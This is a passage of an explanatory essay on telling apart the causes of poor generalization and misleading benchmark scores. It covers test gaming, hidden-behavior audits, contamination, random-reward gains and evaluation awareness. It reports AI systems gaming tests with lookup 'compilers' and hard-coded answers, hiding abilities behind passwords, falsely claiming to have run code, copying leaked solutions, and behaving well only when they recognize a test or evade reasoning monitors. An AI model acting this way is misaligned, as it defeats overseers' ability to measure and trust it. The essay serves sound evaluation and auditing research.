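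Some of the gap clearly came from gaming the tests. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. But weaker models had larger gaps, even though nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests. A failed attempt to make the features work together produces the same gap as no attempt, so the measure mixes gaming with inability. Separating them would require reading the programs or checking whether light tuning closes the gap.

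In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, more capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The trends may differ partly because an agent that can't do the work widens the gap in *SpecBench*, while one that can't find a way to cheat looks honest in *ImpossibleBench*.

When developers suspect two faults, they can repair each separately and then both together. Suppose retraining the invented coding agent without the faulty suites raises its score on users' tasks from 55% to 57%, adding only the fifty examples raises it to 85%, and doing both raises it to 87%. The two faults then look independent, and the missing cases matter far more than the faulty suites. If neither repair had helped without the other, testing each alone would have led the developers to reject two correct explanations.

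Fresh data can also have the same flaw as the old data. In the coding case, the 90% came from test suites and the 55% from human reviewers, so the grading method changed along with the tasks. Reviewers should also judge the agent's work on the fresh same-source tasks. If they found only 60% of it satisfactory, the suites would have been accepting poor work all along. That would point toward a misspecified reward, even though the audit had found few suites with obvious errors.

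### When the right rule is not on the list

Test cases that separate rules can only be used to compare rules that somebody has thought of. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. It seemed to have learned color instead of shape, because it usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment in a simpler maze with more than 1,000 agents.

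Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents again chose the gem. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. A preference for yellow can't explain this change. The agents received each image as three channels, for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in both the red and green channels. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by looking for a bright patch in either one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the agents mostly relied on one channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary and could change with the random seed.

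A test between a red line and a green line helped to reveal this. Neither "go to yellow" nor "go to lines" predicts a preference between them, yet many agents had a clear one. Cases in which every rule on the list predicts indifference are therefore worth including, because a strong preference there means that a rule is missing. The red-or-green choice explained 56% of the variation in the agents' original choice between the gem and the red line, so even the channel explanation is incomplete.

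The objects in a separating case also have to be equally easy to perceive. In the original game, shrinking the image for the agent made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. Scoring has to allow for chance encounters too. Agents heading for a yellow line ran over an invisible object first in about 20% of trials, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek counted an 80% rate as a full preference.

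Some cases look informative but don't help distinguish one learned goal from another. In one of the worlds Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, a mouse can learn to seek either cheese or the dish the cheese lies on. If walls block the way to both, every policy earns zero reward under either goal, so rewards on that level can't distinguish the two.

Retraining a few copies may miss rules that few copies learn. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. At that rate, five retrained copies would include such an agent about 1% of the time.

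### When tuning teaches the ability

Light tuning is supposed to reveal what a model can already do, but it may teach the model something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good enough demonstrations may transmit behavior that a model would not have produced on its own. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add that accuracy and loss curves don't cleanly separate a hidden ability from an absent one. Both can start from the same score and improve with more data.

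They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs. Let ℓᵢ be the number of bits needed to encode the answer to example i just before the model trains on it, and let L_test be the average number of bits the final model needs for a fresh example. With n training examples,

excess description length = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test

Suppose two models each need 20 bits per answer before tuning and 2 bits after fifty examples. One drops to 2 bits after the first example, so its total is 20 + 49 × 2 = 118 bits, an excess of 18 over the 100 bits that fifty answers would take at 2 bits each. The other improves steadily, for a total of 550 bits and an excess of 450. The models start and finish with the same scores, but the second needed 25 times as much information from the examples, which suggests that it was learning something new.

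*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models and reports that drawing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. A single example was sometimes enough to draw out much of a model's performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trainable parameters instead. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully tuned one. Fast early progress doesn't prove that the ability was already there, because the model may just be learning the answer format.

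Restricting the tuning is another way to keep it from teaching. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, looked for behaviors that a model shows only in unusual contexts. They tuned models on blatant examples of a behavior but updated only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. If e(p) is the strength of the behavior afterward, they calculated

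recovered elicitability = e(p) / e(1)

where e(1) is the strength after tuning all of those parameters. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code that it had no means of running, though ordinary test prompts didn't reveal this. With 5% of the parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for this behavior. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which a large automated search for prompts had never produced in the model. Tuning every parameter removed the difference, because the model could then learn all three behaviors.

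The method also worked on five small models with planted behaviors, which ten prompting attacks had failed to distinguish from clean models. But an auditor has to suspect a behavior before writing examples of it, and Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a behavior or raises a false alarm. Models whose behaviors are already known can help measure these errors. For example, in *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tested how well various techniques recovered those abilities.

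Two comparisons would strengthen the evidence from the coding agent's jump to 85%. The developers could tune the agent on fifty more tasks of the old kind to see whether any extra practice helps. They could also tune a model with much weaker coding skills on the same fifty tasks from users. If that model also gained 30 points, the models would be learning something easy from the examples.

### Evidence from inside the model

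Interpretability research, which studies a network's internal activity, can suggest features to test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe a snapshot of the model's internal activity in words and the other to reconstruct the snapshot from that description alone.

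Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model began its answer, as if it had inferred that the user wasn't a native English speaker. In one case, the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne", so the word "vodka" wasn't necessary to cause the switch. They suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers had been left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data. Misspecified data was therefore at least partly responsible for behavior that could have been mistaken for bad generalization.

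Researchers can also edit a model's internal activity. In a small experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system's instructions mentioned a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in a text description of the model's internal activity, converted the change back into activity and applied it to the model. This made odd answers more common than a random change did, which supports the idea that information about the reward drove the choice.

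The written descriptions often contain false details, such as a source that the text never mentions. Their broad themes are more reliable than their specific claims, and a claim is more reliable if it recurs across several neighboring words. In the language-switching case, the description provided a lead, and the training data confirmed it.

### Tracing behavior to training examples

*Training-data attribution* estimates how much each example contributed to a behavior. One standard formula is

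influence of example m = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ

where ∇φ describes how the behavior responds to small changes in the parameters, ∇ℓₘ does the same for the loss on example m, and H describes the curvature of the total loss. The result approximates how the behavior would change if that example counted slightly more in training. For large models, researchers have to approximate H, so they check the estimates by removing examples and retraining.

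The method works very well when a few bad examples stand out. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones and identified the harmful ones with nearly 100% precision. It is less decisive when the whole dataset is bad. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to broader test questions were misaligned. They retrained it twelve times for each way of filtering the data:

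| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| The 20% with the most estimated influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least estimated influence | Almost 55% |

The examples differed, but no small group was responsible for the misalignment. A random 5% of the dataset produced about as much of it as the whole. Attribution helps answer Ngo's question of how much the training signal would have to change. Here, deleting the worst fifth of the examples would not have been nearly enough.

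The estimates worked best on the model that produced them, so a list of harmful examples may not transfer to another model. How harmful an example looked accounted for only part of its influence. *Concept Influence* (2026), which also checks its rankings by retraining, likewise found that examples in the same category contributed unequally. Both approaches start from a known bad behavior, so the coding agent's developers could use either one to check whether the 4% of suites that were faulty had an outsized effect, but not to discover a failure nobody had noticed.

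### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers test such tools by planting a fault in a model and asking someone else to find it. Anthropic ran a blind game in which four teams used a model's training data, internal activity and behavior to look for its hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it.

*AuditBench* makes this kind of test repeatable. It contains 56 models with 14 planted behaviors among them, such as flattery or a subtle loyalty to Russia's interests. All the models were trained not to confess. An AI investigator questions each model, then makes ten guesses about its planted behavior, and succeeds if any guess is right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, which has another model write many openings for the tested model to continue, raised that to 58.0%.

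Tools that read internal activity did less well overall, though they sometimes greatly improved the success rate. On a model biased against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. On models that hard-coded answers to tests, the same tool found features related to programming contests, but the investigator failed to draw the right conclusion.

How the researchers planted the fault affected the success rate more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behavior from documents describing it. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession.

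Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviors. An investigator using it succeeded 59% of the time on *AuditBench*, barely more than with Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool. The add-on reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that did underperform on purpose, but also wrongly reported it in 15.8% of answers from models that didn't. *WaXup* (2026) reports that add-ons of this type quickly memorize the models used to train them, so the diagnostic tool can itself overfit. *WaXup* improves the tool by averaging models' parameters to create more varied training cases.

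A test can reveal a model's individual behaviors without revealing the goal behind them. Shenoy and colleagues tested a model that researchers had trained to exploit 52 supposed biases in the systems that score chatbots' answers. The add-on revealed 16 of the 52 behaviors, but the model never stated that it was seeking high scores. On a similar model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' written descriptions helped investigators identify the common cause but didn't significantly increase the number of behaviors they found. According to Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, investigators succeeded in only 12% to 15% of runs, though that was four to five times the baseline.

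Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than natural ones. Even at the measured detection rates, a clean audit gives limited reassurance. If one model in five has a fault of this kind, and an audit finds 58% of them with no false alarms, a model that passes still has about a 10% chance of being faulty. At the 22% detection rate for the hardest group, that chance is about 16%.

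## What does a benchmark score show about each failure?

Most people evaluating a model can't retrain it or inspect its training data, so they rely on a *benchmark* score, its result on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. A high score may reflect the ability the testers wanted to measure, but the model may also have trained on the questions or satisfied the scoring rule without using that ability. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, that the answer key is wrong, or that the test software works poorly with the model. If the score falls when testers switch to new questions, the old ones may have leaked into the training data, or the new ones may be harder.

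### Reusing the same test

A research field can overfit a test even if no model trains on it. If developers repeatedly check versions of a model against the same test set and keep the best, they are choosing partly by luck. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the chosen model is then no longer independent of the test data, so its score overstates its real accuracy, sometimes substantially.

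As an extreme example, suppose a test has 10,000 questions with two equally common answers. Someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses and sees the score of each. They reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then take a majority vote over all 1,000 sets. The vote scores about 60% on this test and 50% on any other, because each score gave them a little information about this test's answer key.

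Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether something similar had happened in image classification, where researchers had compared models on the same images for almost ten years. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and giving paid workers the same labeling task. The new test had 10,000 images. Let L_S and L_S′ be a model's error on the old and new tests, and L_D and L_D′ its expected error over the two sources. Rearranged slightly, their breakdown of the rise in error is

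L_S′ − L_S = (L_D − L_S) + (L_D′ − L_D) + (L_S′ − L_D′)

The term L_D − L_S measures overfitting to the old test, and L_D′ − L_D measures any difference between the sources. The term L_S′ − L_D′ is due to chance and is about one point at most for a test this large.

Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, from 56.5% to 44.0%. A single model can't show which term is responsible, but a collection of models can. Later models were the product of more tuning on the old test, so if tuning explained their higher scores, they should have lost more on the new images. In fact they lost slightly less. The results lay close to the line

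new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so a 10-point lead on the old test became an 11-point lead on the new one, and the ranking of the models barely changed. When Recht and colleagues built a test from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models recovered almost exactly their original accuracy. The new images were evidently a little harder, despite all the care taken to match them.

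Kaggle competitions allowed a cleaner comparison. Contestants see their scores on one part of the held-out data, while a secret part determines the winner. Both parts come from the same source, so a difference in difficulty can't explain a drop in score from the first to the second. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) recounts that Roelofs and colleagues studied about a hundred of these competitions in 2019 and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that the public scores were a remarkably good guide to the final ranking.

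Choosing settings by their validation scores can still make a model do worse on new data, though on a smaller scale. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) analyzed automated tuning runs and found this in about 40% of them. The ImageNet and Kaggle results are now mainly of historical interest because they concern models whose developers kept the training data separate from the test. Language models train on text from across the internet, which includes many published test questions and their answers.

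### When the model has seen the questions

Contamination can close the gap between training and test scores that normally reveals overfitting, because some test questions are also training examples. A contaminated model may still generalize well. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems of a certain kind and has memorized the answers to a random 30% of the test. It gets the memorized 30% right, plus 60% of the rest, for a score of 72%, and a reader can't tell from that score alone that the model's ability is 60%.

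Searching the training data for copies of a benchmark's questions catches only some leaks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that such a search can miss paraphrased questions, and that training on datasets derived from a benchmark can leak it without an exact match.

A more direct check is to write new questions of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of arithmetic word problems, and called the new set GSM1k. Every model that scored between 40% and 70% on the old set scored lower on the new one, by between 1.0 and 10.1 points. Comparing models with similar original scores is more informative:

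| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b | 53.8% | 51.6% | 2.2 |
| Xwin-Math-7B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 10.1 |
| deepseek-coder-33b-instruct | 41.9% | 40.9% | 1.0 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 40.8% | 33.4% | 7.4 |

Llama-2-70b and Xwin-Math-7B scored within a point of each other on GSM8k but almost nine points apart on GSM1k. If GSM1k were just harder, both models should have lost about the same amount, so something about the models must account for most of the difference. Memorized answers are one possible cause, but a model tuned on many problems in one narrow style could show the same drop without having seen any test questions.

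Recent models show larger drops on programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared scores on 89 coding benchmark tasks with scores on versions that had slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The study also reports that test sets have entered the training data of base models, which are models before any refinement. However, the changes might have made some tasks harder, and ruling that out would require a model that had definitely never been trained on the originals.

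*CleanScore* (2026) concludes that differences in a model's output can show that a public score is fragile but cannot alone explain why. A clean result is also weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. Tests based on paraphrases miss any contamination that survives rewording, and *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites research in which a brief round of reinforcement learning hid contamination introduced by earlier fine-tuning. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that one method that reads a model's internal activity scored 54.0 for texts that appeared once in training and 51.9 for texts that appeared twice, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

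### Wrong answer keys and a retired coding test

Errors in test labels are an older problem. In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong, including at least 6% of those in ImageNet's validation set. Software flagged suspicious labels, and people then checked them. A 6% error rate matters little when the best models score 60%, but it can account for every remaining mistake when they score 94%.

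SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, had a faulty answer key and leaked answers. It contains 500 tasks from real software projects. For each task, the model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its change satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers had screened the tasks for flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and urged other developers to do the same.

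OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution and rejected other correct ones.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.
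- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model often failed. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If nobody could pass those tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Leaked answers make such flaws harder to notice. In one task, the hidden tests use a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. A programmer who solves the problem under another name fails, while a model that has memorized the original fix can pass. In another task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth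 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. These matches show that those tasks were in the models' training data, but they don't show how many points this added to the scores.

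OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) gives the number of public tasks as 731, so roughly 220 would be broken. A separate audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, which suggests that auditors don't fully agree on what counts as broken.

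The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because models were copying solutions from the projects' stored histories of changes. Copying inflates a score just as contamination does, but these models found the answers during the test rather than in training, so the remedy would have been to delete the histories, not to clean the training data.

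### Why did random rewards raise mathematics scores?

A long dispute about a mathematics benchmark shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a higher score. The dispute concerns *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the check with progressively worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on a standard collection of problems and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 other problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

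| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The effect depended on the model. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, mostly gained little from the faulty rewards or got worse.

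Shao and colleagues favored the explanation that training had brought out a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If both accuracy figures had stayed the same, that change alone would have raised the score by about 10 points, or half of the gain. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15.0 points without any training.

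Clipping is the suspected reason that training favored existing habits. It limits how much one update can raise a token's probability, typically to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 50% can rise only to 60%. For a token at 85%, the limit would be 102%, which no probability can reach, so clipping never restrains its rise. Training can therefore strengthen common choices more freely than less common ones, even if the rewards are random.

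Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed contamination instead in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Some text can be predicted without memorization, but the Qwen model's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0% on a newer set of problems, so it had almost certainly trained on much of MATH-500.

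To find out whether this explained the gains, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers, so the model could not have seen them before. They trained on 700 expressions and tested on 300, separately for expressions with five steps and with ten. The answers were often long decimals that the model rarely got exactly right, so the reward gave credit for coming close. For a model's answer a and the true answer b,

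r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, and rewarding the wrong answers made performance collapse.

This experiment weakens the idea that random rewards help any model that is good at mathematics. But besides using new questions, it replaced competition problems with long calculations, and the reward was no longer simply right or wrong. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with ten-step arithmetic, even if neither set had leaked.

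Wu and colleagues also found that part of the gain came from an artificially low starting score. Qwen's base models did much worse when testers put each question in the official chat format, which these models had not learned to use. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement only brought it back to the score it could already reach without the format.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for memorized answers inside the model. During training with faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but became worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo did not show this pattern. Yan and colleagues traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20 and could strengthen or suppress it by adjusting particular neurons there.

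Two details make this evidence less decisive. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion. They also chose the MATH-500 and MinervaMath sets because scores on them had changed most. Yet in Wu and colleagues' completion test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced only 0.37% of the MinervaMath problems. Either that set had leaked in a form the test can't detect, or a large gain is possible without much memorization.

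Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disputed both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and training without it often improved the score, whereas Shao and colleagues had seen no consistent gain without clipping. Random rewards also raised the MATH-500 score of one Llama model from 65.6% to 76.6% before the training run broke down. That model had already been trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model. The result rules out an effect peculiar to Qwen, but it is weaker evidence against contamination, because Chen and colleagues report that both the original Llama and the stronger model showed signs of prior exposure to MATH-500.

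They argue that random rewards harm strong models less. If n of a model's G answers to a problem are correct, the expected loss of useful signal, compared with correct rewards, is n(G − n)/G. With 16 answers, this is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are. The formula helps explain why stronger models train more smoothly. But random rewards reinforce right and wrong answers equally on average, so a smaller loss of signal doesn't explain where an improvement comes from.

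In the latest reply, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also use generated problems but get a different result from Wu and colleagues. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one saved at the end of its main training and the other shortly afterwards, early in a stage with more carefully chosen data. They trained each version 16 times, using the same answers and random rewards for both. On synthetic arithmetic problems, training on answers written by the later version raised the earlier version's score by 2.9 points on average and the later version's by 13.7.

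With answers written by the earlier version, the later version gained an average of 4.5 points across sixteen runs. One run, which rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, accounts for 4.2 of those points. The other fifteen gained less than half a point on average.

Mao and colleagues then replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, random rewards raised the score from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run scored above 23%. Neither version contained a problem to solve, so the training apparently made the model more likely to use skills that the instruction elicited.

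Contamination makes MATH-500 a poor test for Qwen models, but it probably isn't the whole reason for the gains. Reasoning habits, the answer format and ability that earlier training left unused all seem to contribute, in proportions nobody has measured. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. In a revised summary from February 2026, Shao and colleagues write that such gains need not reflect real improvements in capability. Random rewards are still useful as a placebo. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4, so reporting only the first figure would have overstated how much of the gain depended on the rewards being correct.

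### One model, two scores

Even with fresh questions and a correct answer key, a score depends on both the model and the *setup* that runs it. The setup can include the instructions, the tools, the amount of computation and the software that stores the model's notes between steps. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% with the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

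GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on the adapted setup shows that it could reason its way through the tasks it failed on the standard setup, unless the adapted setup supplied part of the reasoning. A reader who saw only the 70.3% from the standard setup might conclude that it couldn't. The standard setup compares models under the same conditions, while an adapted one comes closer to showing what a model can do with suitable support. A rival that scored 80% on the standard setup would look better than GPT-6.2 Astra to a reader who had seen only the 70.3%, and worse to one who had seen only the 100%.

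Small changes to a setup can also affect the score. Shao and colleagues found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could significantly raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score before any training.

The scoring rule can also change what a test measures. The coding tasks that required an unmentioned function name partly measured luck or memory instead of programming, so they are the benchmark equivalent of misspecified data.

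### Passing a safety test by recognizing it

Safety evaluations are harder to interpret because a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and never breaks its rules in those, but breaks them in 5% of real tasks and 5% of the tests it doesn't recognize. Testers will see violations in 0.5% of their scenarios, a tenth of the real rate.

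A model can learn to behave well only in situations that look like tests, without any deliberate deception. This is wrong-but-consistent generalization. If developers reward good behavior only in such situations, the rewards fit both "behave well" and "behave well in situations like these". Barzdukas and colleagues trained a model that answered under one label and refused under another, which shows how completely behavior can depend on such a cue. Writing more scenarios in the same style won't expose the problem, because the model can recognize those too.

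The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's safety report on the model, found that it showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). OpenAI's announcement reports about the same results as for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. These similar scores don't show whether the two models behave similarly in ordinary use, because the newer one may recognize tests more often and behave worse outside them.

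Signs of awareness are also an imperfect measure, because a model may mention a test without changing its behavior, or recognize one without mentioning it. To find out whether recognition changes behavior, testers can do as with the side markers on the X-rays and run the same scenario with and without the details that give it away, such as an obviously fictional company, then compare the violation rates. They can also compare test results with the rate of violations in monitored real use, though a difference there could have other causes, since real tasks are also more varied.

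### What a report has to state

A reader can begin to infer a cause only if the score comes with enough detail to rule out the alternatives.

| What to report | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The number of tasks and runs, with the average as well as the best result | Chance, or the choice of one lucky run |
| How often developers compared versions on this test | Overfitting to the test |
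| When the training data ends, when the questions became public, and the score on matched fresh questions | Contamination |
| The share of faulty tasks in a random sample | A wrong answer key |
| Prompts, tools and computing budget, with a score on the standard setup | A poor or unusually favorable setup |
| For a claimed gain from training, a placebo run and a second family of models | A gain that didn't come from the training signal |
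| For safety tests, the rate of apparent test recognition and the violation rate in real use | Good behavior only under test |

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also asks researchers to give the trained model and the original the same number of attempts per question, and to report how often each declines to answer. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 50 right. After training, it answers all 100 and gets 55 right. Its score rises by five points, but its wrong answers increase from 10 to 45.

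Matched fresh questions are the hardest item to supply, because someone can always object that the new ones are harder, as the new ImageNet photographs were. *Excess Separability* recommends that benchmark creators set aside a random subset of the questions at the start and release it separately, or only on request to people who agree not to redistribute it. A random split makes the two sets equally difficult on average, so a higher score on the main set suggests exposure, provided that the reserved set hasn't leaked too. The reserved set has to be fairly large, because with 800 main questions, 200 reserved questions and an accuracy of about 80%, chance alone can produce a difference of six points.

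Developers could also insert some test questions into the training data on purpose. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) tested this on the Hubble models, whose creators had inserted texts at random. Knowing which questions each model had seen made it possible to estimate how much exposure raised the score and correct for it. The corrected score had much less error than the contaminated one. The experiment covered only exact copies, and the method requires the developer's cooperation, whereas the creators of a new test can set questions aside without anyone's permission.
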